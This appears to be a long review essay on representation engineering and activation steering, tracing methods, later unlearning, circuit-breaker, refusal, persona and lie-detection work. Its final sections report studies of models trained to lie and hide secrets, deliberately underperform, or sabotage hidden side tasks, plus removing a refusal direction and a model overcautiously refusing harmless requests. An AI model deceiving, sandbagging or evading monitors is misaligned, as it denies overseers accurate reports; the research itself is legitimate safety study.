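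Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, wrote several blog posts in 2023 about using steering to reduce sycophancy, improve honesty and probe models for weaknesses. Zou and colleagues cite three of them. In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B, which stands for the behaviour or its opposite. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. The sycophancy vector had little effect, and adding it slightly reduced sycophancy, from 63% to 60%.

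| Date | Work | Source of the direction | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Mikolov and colleagues | Difference between two words | Find regularities in word vectors |
| July 2016 | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Principal component of ten word pairs | Reduce gender bias |
| November 2017 | Kim and colleagues | Linear classifier | Explain networks in human concepts |
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent, then a difference of averages | Control text without retraining |
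| December 2022 | Burns and colleagues | Logical consistency, or a principal component of pairs | Recover what models know |
| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Difference of averages in selected heads | Close the gap between knowing and telling |
| August 2023 | Turner and colleagues | Difference between two prompts | Bring out hidden abilities |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Mainly a principal component of pairs | Top-down transparency |
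| December 2023 | Panickssery and colleagues | Average over many answer pairs | Test steering on safety-related behaviour |

### An emerging area with no analogue

Zou and colleagues cite every earlier work in the table except the one by Subramani and his co-authors, and say that they are "building on this line of work". But they also write in their introduction that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", and on the next page they set out to "identify and characterize the emerging area of representation engineering". If researchers had already begun to work with representations in this way, the view would seem to have had an analogue.

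One can reconcile the statements by separating a set of techniques from a view about what explains thought. Many people had used directions in activation space, but perhaps nobody had argued that representations should be the main unit of analysis. This is a fair reading of the text, but it leaves an awkward choice about how much a machine-learning analogue of the Hopfieldian view must contain. If the analogue only has to treat patterns across many units as carriers of concepts and test their effects, Kim's team had one in 2017. If it must also explain computation as movement through a space, the 2023 paper didn't supply one either.

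The first statement is therefore best read as a remark about how people in machine learning talked, and the second is the better guide to where the techniques came from.

### What the October paper added

Some of the paper's contributions have no close match in the earlier work:

- Function templates. Burns's team compared different answers to a question, and Turner's compared short prompts. Zou and colleagues compared two opposed roles with the same response, which let them study functions as well as concepts.
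- Contrast vectors computed afresh for each input. Earlier researchers had found vectors for individual inputs by gradient descent. Getting them from a pair of instructions required no such search.
- LoRRA. Small adapters were already a standard way to fine-tune a model, but here they learned to reproduce a steered pattern of activations. The steering methods of 2022 and 2023 described above all left the weights alone.
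- The combination of prediction, steering and removal tests on the same directions.
- Breadth, from power-seeking to memorised quotations.
- The name.

The tests are less novel individually. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues had removed the directions found by probes and measured how much a model's performance suffered. Li's team had compared several directions by how well they steered a model. Individual safety topics also had precedents. In 2019, for example, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported that the vectors a model assigned to texts were arranged partly by commonsense morality.

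LoRRA and the contrast vector seem to come from practical knowledge of training and running language models. Someone who had never heard of emergence could have wanted a steering method that adapts to its input, found that it took a lot of compute, and trained the model to imitate it. Zou and colleagues give this need for compute as their reason for LoRRA.

Function templates are the technique that the framing most plausibly helped to suggest. Zou and colleagues model LAT on brain-imaging experiments in which a volunteer performs one task that requires a mental function and another that does not. Someone with that design in mind would naturally look for a pair of tasks that differ only in whether the model is being honest. But neuroscientists of many persuasions use brain imaging, so the idea would have come more from experimental neuroscience than from the Hopfieldian view or complex-systems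 theory. Telling a chatbot to play two opposite characters is also an obvious idea for anyone who writes prompts.

### How much does parallel invention prove?

Turner's post and Li's paper appeared a month apart, and both showed that adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations could change its output. Steering would therefore have existed by the summer of 2023 even if Zou and colleagues had never read Anderson or Barack and Krakauer. Reading truth from principal components would have existed too, since it was already ten months old when Zou's paper came out.

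Steering probably had two independent lines of development in 2023, Turner's and Li's, and both drew on the 2022 steering vectors. Turner's team describes Li's method as an independent development, although Li's paper cites Turner's work. Panickssery's December paper has Turner as a co-author and builds directly on activation addition, so it hardly counts as a separate discovery.

Burns wrote his paper with three co-authors, including Jacob Steinhardt, who published his safety lessons from complex systems the following year. Burns had also worked with Hendrycks on a 2021 dataset about ethics. So the closest precursor of LAT came from people who knew the complex-systems view well, and private conversations about it could have had some influence. But the paper justifies its method by the logic of truth and falsehood, and Steinhardt's list of lessons didn't include looking for representations.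 These connections are weak evidence that the method depended on the complex-systems framing, because the published reasoning is complete without it.

Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July also helps explain the timing. All of these methods require access to a model's internal activations, and the releases gave researchers outside the large companies that access for models good enough to hold a conversation, play a role or tell a convincing lie. The releases don't fully explain the timing, since Turner's team first used GPT-2-XL, which was four years old, but they help explain why studies of honesty in chat models clustered in 2023.

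Parallel invention is weaker evidence of how widely others would have applied the methods. Li's team studied truthfulness, and Turner's team mostly varied topic and mood. Neither had looked for representations of power-seeking, risk or memorisation, so their success doesn't show that someone else would soon have looked for them.

The earlier work of the 2023 authors is a better clue to why they chose these concepts. Hendrycks and several co-authors had created the dataset that supplied the paper's scenarios about utility and morality. Zou, Hendrycks and others had helped write the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, whose paper supplied the scenarios about power. Zou had led the work on automated jailbreaks that provided the harmful instructions. These researchers had been trying to make AI systems behave ethically since at least 2021, so once they had a general method for finding concepts, they already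 had the materials to try it on these ones. The section on emotion starts from news stories about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their choice of concepts would make sense even if they had never thought about complexity.

Panickssery's paper offers similar evidence. Five of its seven behaviours, including survival instinct and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, came from test questions that Anthropic had released in 2022. The paper is not an independent test, because it appeared after representation engineering had a name and cites it. But anyone with a steering method already had access to a list of safety-related behaviours.

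### The case for the framing

Defenders of the framing can point out that having the datasets does not explain the confidence to use one procedure on all of them, and that an expectation of general rules could explain it. Most of the precursors aimed at a particular problem, such as gender bias or false answers. Hendrycks held the complex-systems view by 2022, so he did not add it after seeing the results, and it may well have affected how ambitious the project was. However, Kim's method was also meant to work for any concept a user chose, and its inventors arrived at that goal by thinking about what users needed.

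Zou and colleagues distinguish their programme from activation engineering, the name Turner's team had already given to steering a model by changing its activations. They describe that field as applying vectors to frozen models, whereas they aim to gain insight from "both reading and control experiments" and to introduce ways of tuning representations. They are right about tuning, because LoRRA changes the model's weights, but only partly right about reading and control. Activation addition was purely a steering method, but Li's team had used probes to decide where to steer, and had found that the model represented truth along more than one direction.

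Other researchers draw the boundary between activation engineering and representation engineering differently or not at all. Turner and colleagues say the main difference is that they steer different models on different tasks. Panickssery and colleagues treat the two terms as names for one set of techniques. Even if the boundary is real, it separates methods that only steer from methods that also read and retrain, and combining these doesn't require a theory of complex systems.

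A more subtle defence is that these ideas had entered machine learning long before 2023. Mikolov and his co-authors trace word vectors to work on distributed representations that Geoffrey Hinton presented at a cognitive science conference in 1986. Hinton also built on Hopfield's networks in the 1980s. On this account, everyone who later looked for meaning in patterns across many units was relying on a view of the mind that Hopfield had helped to create, whether or not they knew it. This history is plausible, but by 2013 the influence had reached Mikolov through the design of the networks, so later researchers could find and use directions without anyone restating the argument.

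## Did the framing change the research that came after?

Later researchers mostly adopted the tools of representation engineering without its theory. Even the original group mainly gave practical reasons for its methods in follow-up papers. Complex-systems ideas continued to appear in talks and essays, and a few papers on reasoning used the Hopfieldian view.

### What the original group did next

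For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, Zou and Phan, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computers. They then used a method much like LoRRA to try to remove the biological and computing knowledge from models, so that even a jailbroken model could not supply it.

Their contrasting prompts told the model that it was a novice or an expert at some topic, and the difference in its activations gave a direction towards ignorance. They then trained the model to move its activations on texts about hazardous topics towards the original activations plus a multiple of this direction. A second loss kept its activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after this training; guessing would score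 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The smaller model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, so the method removed more than the researchers wanted. They say representation engineering inspired the method, and they explain it by the idea that representations encode knowledge and that changing them can guide a model. They cite Turner's team for the same idea. Their explanation doesn't mention emergence or the Hopfieldian view.

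Li and colleagues first thought a direction towards ignorance would be more precise than a generic one. But a later version, RMU, pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction that doesn't represent novices or anything else. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls this kind of change "feature-agnostic". RMU therefore keeps only the control half of representation engineering and drops the reading half. It still fits the top-down view in one respect, since researchers can use it without knowing which components hold the knowledge.

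The group's next method also didn't use a reading vector. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations on harmful text were at right angles to the original model's, which interrupts a harmful answer as the model writes it. The name "circuit breakers" refers to electrical circuits. The models resisted a wide range of attacks with little loss of ability, although Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that the tests may have overestimated their robustness.

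The paper gives practical reasons for this design. Training a model to refuse leaves gaps that attackers find, and training it against known attacks often fails against new ones. A model also writes an answer in many steps, and a defence can interrupt any of them. The authors describe harmful output as a sequence of internal states, which sounds Hopfieldian. But their training compares activations on the same text before and after the change, and doesn't model how one state leads to the next. They mention the contrast with "bottom-up" research once, when they say that attempts to remove harmful circuits had not worked well enough.

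When Zou presented the same work in a talk that October, complex systems had a much larger role. Zou compared the rules that researchers should look for in neural networks to the ideal gas law and to a regularity in language. In most languages, one can predict how often a word occurs from its rank, roughly as

*frequency = frequency of the commonest word / rank*

so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. Circuit breakers do not provide a rule of this kind. They need examples of harmful text and something to train towards, but no law relating one representation to another. The authors may well have had the theory in mind in both cases, since readers of a paper on defences mainly want to know whether the defence works. But they could evidently explain the method without it.

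### Utility Engineering and rules at a higher level

The group came closest to a general rule in a study that mostly used models' answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They assumed that the utility a model assigns to an outcome varies around an average *μ* with a spread *σ*. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

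*P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

where Φ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The utility they gave a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes than it was in smaller models. Larger models' utilities were more similar to one another than smaller models' were.

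These regularities hold across many models and can be described without referring to the models' parts, so they fit the advice Hendrycks took from Gell-Mann better than a direction for honesty does. But the justification comes from utility theory, which economists and decision theorists developed. The main evidence is the models' answers. Activations provide supporting evidence, since linear probes could predict a model's utilities from them, and more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as one of several examples of models forming representations that nobody taught them.

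*Utility Engineering* uses the word "emergent" throughout for values that developers did not program and that become more coherent with scale. Writers on complex systems use the word in a similar way, so the framing may have influenced how the researchers described their findings and what they expected to find. An influence on the experiment is harder to see, because inferring utilities from choices between two options is an old technique.

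### Chain of thought as movement

The clearest example of other researchers taking up the framing is in work on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) credits representation engineering with the idea of viewing models from the Hopfieldian perspective. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a method for locating mistakes in reasoning and making the reasoning more robust.

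They treat an instruction such as "let's think step by step" as a stimulus and the model's answer as an action. Their procedure is essentially LAT, applied to each question with and without the instruction. They call the resulting differences in activations "neural populations" and use their first principal component to define a representation space. They describe reasoning as movement between such spaces, and control it by steering along the directions they found. They report more robust reasoning on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems.

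The neuroscientific terms fit this procedure loosely. A population here is the difference between two recordings, rather than a set of neurons as in neuroscience. The directions come from a token that the model processes before it has written any reasoning, so they cannot by themselves show how one step leads to the next. Hu and colleagues leave attractors and state spaces to future work. The Hopfieldian view gave them a reason to study reasoning through representations, but they took their measurement methods from representation engineering.

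### Curved paths

Other researchers have moved closer to the Hopfieldian picture by paying attention to the shape of activation space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines the circle on which language models place the days of the week. Ordinary steering moves activations along a straight line. If the days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 from the centre, far from the activations for any day.

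The team asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the model's activations along it. The most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. When they moved the activations along the straight path instead, the most probable answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

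They also tested whether the geometry of the activations matched the geometry of the answers. For each pair of answers, they compared the distance between the activations with the distance between the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. The table shows the correlations for two ways of measuring the distance between activations.

| Task | Along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
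| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then worked in the opposite direction, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The activations they found followed the curve. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the search did not start from the curve.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem when a model had to infer a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Steering in a straight line moved the centre of its predictions from 300 towards 700, but by the time the centre reached 500, the predictions were much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread nearly constant.

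*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, gives a formula that covers both kinds of path. Let *z* be a concept's current strength and *γ(z)* the matching point on a learned curve. To raise the strength by *α*, one adds

*v = γ(z + α) − γ(z)*

On a straight line, *v* is the same from every starting point. On the curve *γ(z) = (z, z²)*, raising the strength from 0 to 1 requires adding (1, 1), but raising it from 1 to 2 requires adding (1, 3).

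Steering along curved paths has clear advantages for concepts with a known order or cycle. The evidence is more mixed for the behaviours that safety researchers care about, such as honesty, where nobody has named the steps between dishonest and honest. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that a nonlinear method beat steering with a principal component in some cases. On data about corrigibility, different groups of activations needed different steering directions, which would explain why one fixed vector did worse.

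But a better straight vector can also help. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removed the parts of ordinary steering vectors to which the model's behaviour was most abruptly sensitive. The corrected vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.97) but steered open-ended writing better in all 25 conditions tested. Some failures of standard steering may therefore come from poorly chosen vectors rather than from the curvature of the concepts.

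This research draws less on the Hopfieldian view than its vocabulary suggests. Wurgaft and colleagues drew on conceptual spaces, an idea from cognitive science in which the distance between two concepts represents how similar they are. They cite Hopfield for energy functions, which they use to measure how natural a sequence of outputs is. The experimenters also impose the paths, whereas Barack and Krakauer explain thought by movement that the system makes by itself.

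### Refusal, personas and emotions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the best-known later work on a single direction, gives the linear representation hypothesis as its background. The researchers found a direction in each of 13 open chat models by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to explain the benefits of yoga, which one model described as potentially dangerous.

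They said that progress in mechanistic interpretability and activation steering had inspired them, and cited the 2023 paper as one of three examples of steering. They also cited it, with several others, for using contrasting inputs and for finding that models represent harmlessness as a direction. Their argument does not draw on complex systems.

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, apply the same kind of arithmetic to character. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure starts from a written description of a trait, collects responses with and without it, and takes the difference between the two sets' average activations. The textbook explains the method through the idea that personality traits correspond to linear directions. Developers can use the vectors to monitor or suppress a trait, including one that further training introduced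 by accident. By July 2026 other groups had adopted the tool. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), for example, used it to audit open models.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues built on persona vectors in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to map characters in three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged its activations in each role. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first component ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling a helpful assistant. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the difference between the model's usual activations and its average activations in the other roles.

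They then followed models through whole conversations. Requests for help with code kept a model near the assistant end, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature tended to make it drift away. Drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies. To prevent it, the researchers set a limit on how far the activations could move. If *v* is the axis, with length 1, and *τ* is the lowest score allowed, one can write this as

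*a′ = a + max(0, τ − a · v) v*

With *τ* = 2, an activation that scores 5 stays the same, and one that scores −1 moves up to 2. This intervention depends on the model's current activation, unlike a fixed steering vector, so it resembles the feedback that Leveson recommends for controlling complex systems.

The study has several features a Hopfieldian would look for, including a space with few dimensions, a region the model usually occupies, and movement over time that helps explain mistakes. It also found something like a general rule. Although the axis has to be computed separately for each model, the roles fell along the first component in nearly the same order in all three, with correlations above 0.92. Later components agreed less well. Lu and colleagues reached these results by extending persona vectors, and they present the work as a way to understand the character that developers train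 a model to play.

Later work on emotion, which the 2023 paper studied briefly, shows most directly how researchers remember that paper. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed directions prominent in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

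In one check, the researchers changed only the number in a sentence about how much of a painkiller the user had taken, and the emotion readings changed with the dose. In another, the model chose between pairs of activities, and each activity received a chess-style rating based on its wins and losses. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple averages of word vectors can reproduce much of the evidence that such emotions are readable, so the steering experiments, which add vectors to the model, matter more for showing what the vectors do.

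Sofroniew and colleagues describe the 2023 work as a "broader investigation of linear representations", a description that mentions neither the top-down programme nor complex systems. They expected to find emotions because a model trained on human writing has to predict what frightened or angry people will say next, and it uses the same knowledge when it plays an assistant. This reason depends on the training data, and would apply just as well if neural networks were simple systems.

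### Top-down and bottom-up after 2023

Surveys helped the top-down label spread. In *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) divided the field into a bottom-up view, mechanistic interpretability, and a top-down view, representation engineering, and called the two complementary. A year later, Bartoszcze and colleagues repeated the contrast but defended the top-down approach by appealing to superposition, a theory that circuit researchers had developed. The label therefore remained in use without part of its original justification.

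The division still describes where a study begins, but it no longer separates two groups of researchers very well. Arditi and colleagues started with refusal, found a direction for it, then studied how certain jailbreaks stop the model from passing the direction's signal between tokens. The emotion study appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its research on circuits. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, credits "linear representation engineering" with advancing the "mechanistic understanding" of refusal.

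Later work on refusal shows how top-down and bottom-up methods can be combined. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used a top-down method to find different directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. To help explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, a bottom-up tool from mechanistic interpretability that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They found a shared core of refusal features, together with others that affected the style of each kind of refusal.

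Some neuroscientists also see no conflict between complexity and mechanism. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary on the emotion study, calls for new tools to understand "mechanism in complex systems".

### What can be credited to the framing?

The framing seems to have had little effect on methods. Later researchers mostly computed differences of averages, trained probes or trained activations towards a target. They improved these techniques when they found practical problems. The main exception is the work on chain of thought, where researchers used the Hopfieldian view to find a new use for LAT. The more ambitious geometric work of 2026 came largely from other sources.

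The framing's effect on which concepts researchers chose to study is harder to judge. The 2023 paper showed that one procedure could be tried on many safety-related concepts, and later studies of refusal and emotion cite it for particular findings. But companies that sell chatbots have obvious reasons to study refusal and character, and the emotion study begins with the emotional reactions that models sometimes appear to show.

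The framing had its clearest effect on public argument. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that complex systems should be studied from the top down. They then list unlearning, honesty, robustness to attack and the editing of AIs' values as their group's achievements with representation engineering, and present them as progress made without mechanistic understanding. The papers behind the list make narrower claims, and one of the methods steers towards a random direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the theory to present these varied techniques as a single alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which makes it easier to ask for a change in funding.

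There is less evidence that the framing led funders or laboratories to change course. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025, two months before the essay appeared, that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It cited disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more mechanistic research in April, and the company later also published work on personas and emotions. AI2050 supported Hendrycks, so at least one funder backed representation engineering, but the 2023 results alone could have persuaded it. Hendrycks and Hiscott want attention to mechanistic research to depend on its track record, and people can apply that standard without accepting any theory of complex systems.

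## Have the methods held up, and does that favour the top-down view?

Directions in activation space have held up better for detecting concepts than for steering models. In a large 2025 comparison, steering with directions did worse than telling the model what to do, and in some tests it pushed many answers the wrong way. Newer lie detectors do well on realistic tasks, but they need far more training data than the 2023 ones, and the best are often not linear.

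Such results could support three different claims: that directions are useful tools, that representations explain a model's behaviour better than circuits do, and that complex-systems theory is a good guide to research. Most of the tests only measure how well a tool works.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared 15 methods for detecting or steering concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each one, another language model wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses.

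In the detection test, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

In the steering test, the model followed everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), and the researchers combined the ratings as

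*score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)*

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. A model that talks about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
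| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Simple directions detected concepts very well, but so did a classifier that only counted words. Most of these concepts have a characteristic vocabulary, but honesty doesn't, so these high scores are little evidence of how well a direction would detect lying.

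LAT, the 2023 reading method, did badly at both tasks. Wu and colleagues built it from random pairs of activations, taken from texts that differed in much more than the concept, whereas Zou and colleagues had used prompts that made the model consider the concept or gave it two opposed roles. The result is good evidence against principal components as an all-purpose method, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 results on honesty. Someone with labelled examples would still do better averaging the differences.

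Prompting won the steering test easily, perhaps partly because the task suited it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench took its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific. Prompting a model not to seek power may be harder than prompting it to mention a bridge, and a user can sometimes override a developer's prompt.

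Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what prompts do to activations. A prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the token's own activation *a*:

*a′ = a + α max(0, a · w + b) z*

Here *z* is the steering vector, *α* sets the overall strength, and *w* and *b* are learned. With *w* = (1, 0), *b* = −1 and *α* = 1, a token with activation (3, 0) receives 2*z* and a token with activation (0.5, 0) receives nothing. When trained to imitate successful prompts, this method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. A single direction can evidently reproduce much of a prompt's effect if its strength varies from token to token.

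### When steering backfires

Averages can hide failures on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question they calculated

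*m = logit of the desired answer − logit of the other answer*

A logit is the number that a model turns into a probability. They measured *m* at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that steering makes the desired answer less likely.

On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. Suppose steering raises *m* by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average still rises by 0.8, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector works.

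Irrelevant details explained part of the variation. Although the researchers had balanced the position of the desired answer in the training data, the vector for one kind of corrigibility worked better when that answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. The vectors usually still worked, though less well, when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem for safety, because developers most want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

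*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for causes of unreliable steering in 36 datasets of this kind. Steering was more reliable when the activations for desired and undesired answers were well separated along the vector. Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The thesis concludes that steering fails where a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may instead mix behaviours that the model represents separately, in which case each behaviour could still have its own straight direction.

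These models are small and old, so the exact failure rates may not apply to current ones. Side effects also depend heavily on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and measured its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. One method kept the score within about three points of normal. Another caused a large drop when steering for honesty, because it also altered text that needed no correction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench would miss many such effects because it measures only fluency and whether the model follows instructions.

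### Lie detectors on harder tests

The strongest results for reading are in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the model should recognise, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the text. They trained several kinds of probe on these transcripts, then tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

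On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agents' actions. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of steps after sabotage began that one probe caught was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the share caught by a monitor using Kimi K3, another large open model. The comparison left out monitors that can read an agent's written reasoning.

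Four months earlier, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had found much worse results with models trained to lie. They trained models to have a secret, such as fabricating citations about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They kept only the lies where the model's reasoning showed it knew the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained lies. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

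Both probes still had an AUROC of about 0.75, so they tended to rank lies above honest answers. Part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues retested seven of these secrets and added one of their own. Their most flexible probe had an AUROC above 0.9 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. A much simpler method did about as well. When a lying model answered "No", it still gave "Yes" a higher probability than an honest model did, and using that probability to detect lies gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. For these lies, examining the model's internals added little to asking it a question and checking how confident it was in its answer.

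The failure on mathematics shows how hard these tests are to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when asked, the model did not believe it had the hidden goal, and the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but almost any missed lie could be explained this way. The problem is circular, as Cooney and colleagues explain, because proving that a model believes something is already a form of lie detection.

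Earlier results have also weakened when rechecked. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on almost the same data as the 2023 honesty direction and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the work and found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens rather than whole answers. Correcting this reduced the share caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

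### What did the honesty direction detect?

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested the 2023 honesty direction on Llama 3.3. In one test, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a detector that tracks truth should score the first higher, while one that tracks obedience should score the second higher. The honesty direction had an AUROC of 0.069 for truth, meaning it scored the wrong but obedient answer as more honest about 93% of the time.

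*The Truth Was Never Gone* explains how such a reversal can happen. If every training example is both true and what the instructions called for, a probe for truth and a probe for obedience are the same probe. When the two properties come apart completely,

*AUROC for truth + AUROC for obedience = 1*

so 0.069 for one means 0.931 for the other.

Better training data fixed this failure, and the probe was still linear. The stress-test researchers trained it on simple facts, including cases in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test and 0.976 when Llama was playing characters such as flat-earthers, where the 2023 direction scored 0.824. The researchers had designed the training data with the obedience test in mind, so the result on the characters is more informative.

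The wording of the training prompts affects a probe's performance more than we would expect if every wording revealed the same direction for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 and found that the wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On a test of lying under pressure, probes trained with the standard wording had an AUROC of 0.374, and wording about that kind of lie raised it to 0.697. Probes trained on each test's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten tests. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the examples, but the direction that separated them varied with the type of deception. Some of these probes may also have learned quirks of their datasets.

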